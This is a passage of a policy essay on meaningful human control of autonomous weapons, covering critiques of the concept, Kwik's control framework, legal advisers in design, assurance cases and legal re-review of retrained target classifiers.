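Other critics say "meaningful human control" is too vague for lawyers and engineers alike. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), its researcher Jovana Davidovic argues that most policy proposals rest on vague calls for control or judgement, and that policymakers need a clear taxonomy of the purposes, types and targets of human engagement. Trabucco finds the concept vague, with little practice behind it and no global consensus. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, adds that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore how armed forces operate. Wood, by contrast, thinks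 some definitions are precise enough to work as disguised bans, because they rule out any use without live oversight.

Vagueness is a bigger problem in a contract than in a treaty. Military lawyers regularly apply vague terms such as "excessive" and "feasible" to particular attacks, but a supplier cannot build a gun to a specification that vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini call the requirement "little more than an empty box", but they also credit its ambiguity with helping states that disagree to keep talking. The phrase could serve as the stated purpose of a treaty, though it is useless as a specification.

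In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen approaches the debate from human factors research and argues that machines have only bounded autonomy, much as the economist Herbert Simon argued that people have only bounded rationality. People activate every autonomous weapon and program its parameters, even when it searches for its own targets. For example, the naval guns Phalanx and Goalkeeper, developed in the 1970s, engage whatever falls within the limits on speed and angle of approach that operators have set. Schraagen concludes that human control is possible because there are always bounds.

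A weapon can be autonomous and still under human control if it acts within bounds that people have set, but the people responsible may not understand those bounds or have chosen them well. The criteria in Patriot's software were bounds of this kind, and a British Tornado coming in to land met them. Schraagen notes that guns like Phalanx will destroy friendly targets that fit the target profile. The bounds of a classifier that learned from examples are even harder to inspect, because no programmer wrote them down.

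Schraagen also warns of a gap between demonstrations and real use, particularly between peacetime tests and war. His example is the disappointing record of self-driving cars up to 2023. This is now dated, because driverless taxis have since entered commercial service in several American cities, though within areas their operators have mapped. The warning is still important for weapons, because an enemy will try to deceive the gun in ways that a contractor flying target drones at it does not.

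### Kwik's elements of control

Several proposals would connect legal duties to engineering evidence more directly. The lawyer Jonathan Kwik, in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviewed official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021 and looked for what they had in common. His framework follows the person who decides to deploy the weapon:

1. The deployer learns how the weapon works, what the surroundings are like and how the two will interact, including what an enemy might do to interfere.
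2. The deployer decides whether to use this weapon at all, which Kwik regards as the most powerful form of control.
3. If the answer is yes, the deployer restricts the settings, the area and the time, and may keep a live link so that an operator can intervene.

Kwik's five elements include prediction and accountability, but he treats both as results of these steps. A commander who understands the gun and has restricted it should be able to predict what it will do, and would find it hard to claim ignorance afterwards. Kwik found real opposition to only one component, the live link, which some sources consider essential and others unnecessary.

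For the gun, this order helps testers decide what to give the commander and when. The classifier's known failures and the comparison with the jammer are useful before the commander chooses a weapon, and debris maps are useful when the commander sets the sector. The framework also allows tighter limits, such as five minutes over empty fields, to partly compensate for the risk when the commander does not understand a new version of the classifier. But a limit helps only with the failures it covers, and someone who doesn't understand the software may choose the wrong limit.

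Kwik derived the framework from documents and did not test it with commanders. He says the next step is to test it against IHL, to establish, for instance, how much transparency and reconnaissance the law requires. In comments published with *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, one peer reviewer praised the paper but thought it might underestimate the "black box" problem in AI. The framework also starts after design and procurement. If the gun has no setting that closes one sector, Kwik's commander can only refuse to use it, which is a hard choice when drones are already approaching.

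### Lawyers in the design meetings

Trabucco wants legal advisers involved from the beginning, because otherwise the engineers' technical choices effectively determine whether a weapon can comply with IHL. For example, if an engineer saved bandwidth by sending the gun's operator a still image every five seconds, a lawyer might ask how the crew would verify a moving target. The lawyer would need to know which legal duty the choice affects, but not the right frame rate.

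Governments have adopted parts of this idea. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, the American directive requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another review before fielding. British policy requires the analysis of function allocation to supply evidence for legal reviews. *Principles into Practice*, a discussion tool made with Dstl, the British defence laboratory, is meant to raise awareness of the ministry's ethical principles for AI by getting project teams to discuss them at the earliest stages. It does not replace legal advice on specific components, such as a sensor.

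None of these rules is evidence that a lawyer has ever changed a design. Trabucco recommends early involvement but does not describe a programme that tried it. A programme could collect the evidence with fairly little effort by recording each requirement that a lawyer added or changed, then checking at acceptance how many the finished gun included. If it included few of them, having lawyers at every meeting achieved little.

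A lawyer who has spent three years helping to design the gun may be reluctant to conclude that it is unlawful. The ministry should therefore give the formal legal review to somebody else, who can still use the first lawyer's records.

### Assurance cases for legal claims

An assurance case extends the idea of a safety case to other kinds of claim. For the gun, the main claim might be that a commander can take the precautions IHL requires when using it over the southern fields for ten minutes at a time. The argument would break this down into smaller claims:

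| Claim | Evidence | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The crew can stop the gun in time | Stop trials at night, with a full display | Whether four seconds is soon enough at this site |
| The crew can recognise harmless objects | Image trials, with separate results for each kind of light and weather | Whether the remaining errors are acceptable |
| The commander knows where debris will fall | Firing trials and a map | Whether the expected harm is excessive today |
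| The gun stays within its limits | Fault tests, including a jammed link | Whether the limits suit today's traffic |

The last column is the main reason to write such a case. A test report tends to end with "passed", which a busy official may take to mean "lawful". In the case, the engineer signs for the evidence, and a lawyer or commander signs for each judgement. The case can also list conditions that would make it invalid, such as a move to a town.

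Britain has long required safety cases for military equipment, but a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had one still caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was already safe. They produced extensive documentation to support that assumption.

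The same could happen with a legal claim, particularly if the supplier writes the case and the ministry wants the gun. One remedy is to pay an independent team to write the opposing case. The team would look for situations in which the gun meets all its requirements but the commander still cannot take a precaution. A good first scenario would be a raid at sunset with the market open. The Nimrod case supports this remedy, but it concerned mechanical safety, so it doesn't show how well the method works for legal claims.

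### Legal reviews after updates

According to the ICRC, states already have a duty to review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or effects. This includes changes through machine learning that affect how the weapon selects or engages targets. The reviewer has to be able to anticipate how the weapon will operate, so the weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable.

If the gun's supplier retrains the classifier every month, each new version selects slightly different objects. Read literally, the duty then requires twelve reviews a year. If each review took two months, the supplier would replace each version before the lawyers had finished assessing it.

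The ministry could allow fewer updates, which is sensible unless the enemy changes its drones every few weeks. Alternatively, the reviewer could specify in advance which changes reopen the review. These might be a new category of target, a slower stop, or any new mistake involving helicopters, compared with the last version that a lawyer fully reviewed. A retrained classifier can make fewer mistakes overall and still add new ones. If any of these involves a helicopter, the lawyer needs to review the system again before the gun returns to automatic mode.

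This arrangement requires the lawyer and the engineers to agree on what counts as a relevant mistake, and it works best if they did this when they wrote the requirements. It helps only if the ministry is prepared to keep an update out of service while the lawyer reviews it, even during a campaign. The ICRC acknowledges that autonomous weapons make strong reviews difficult in practice, and says that reviews cannot replace agreed international limits.

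The lawyer should also ask for new trials with operators, because the crew learned to watch for the old classifier's mistakes.
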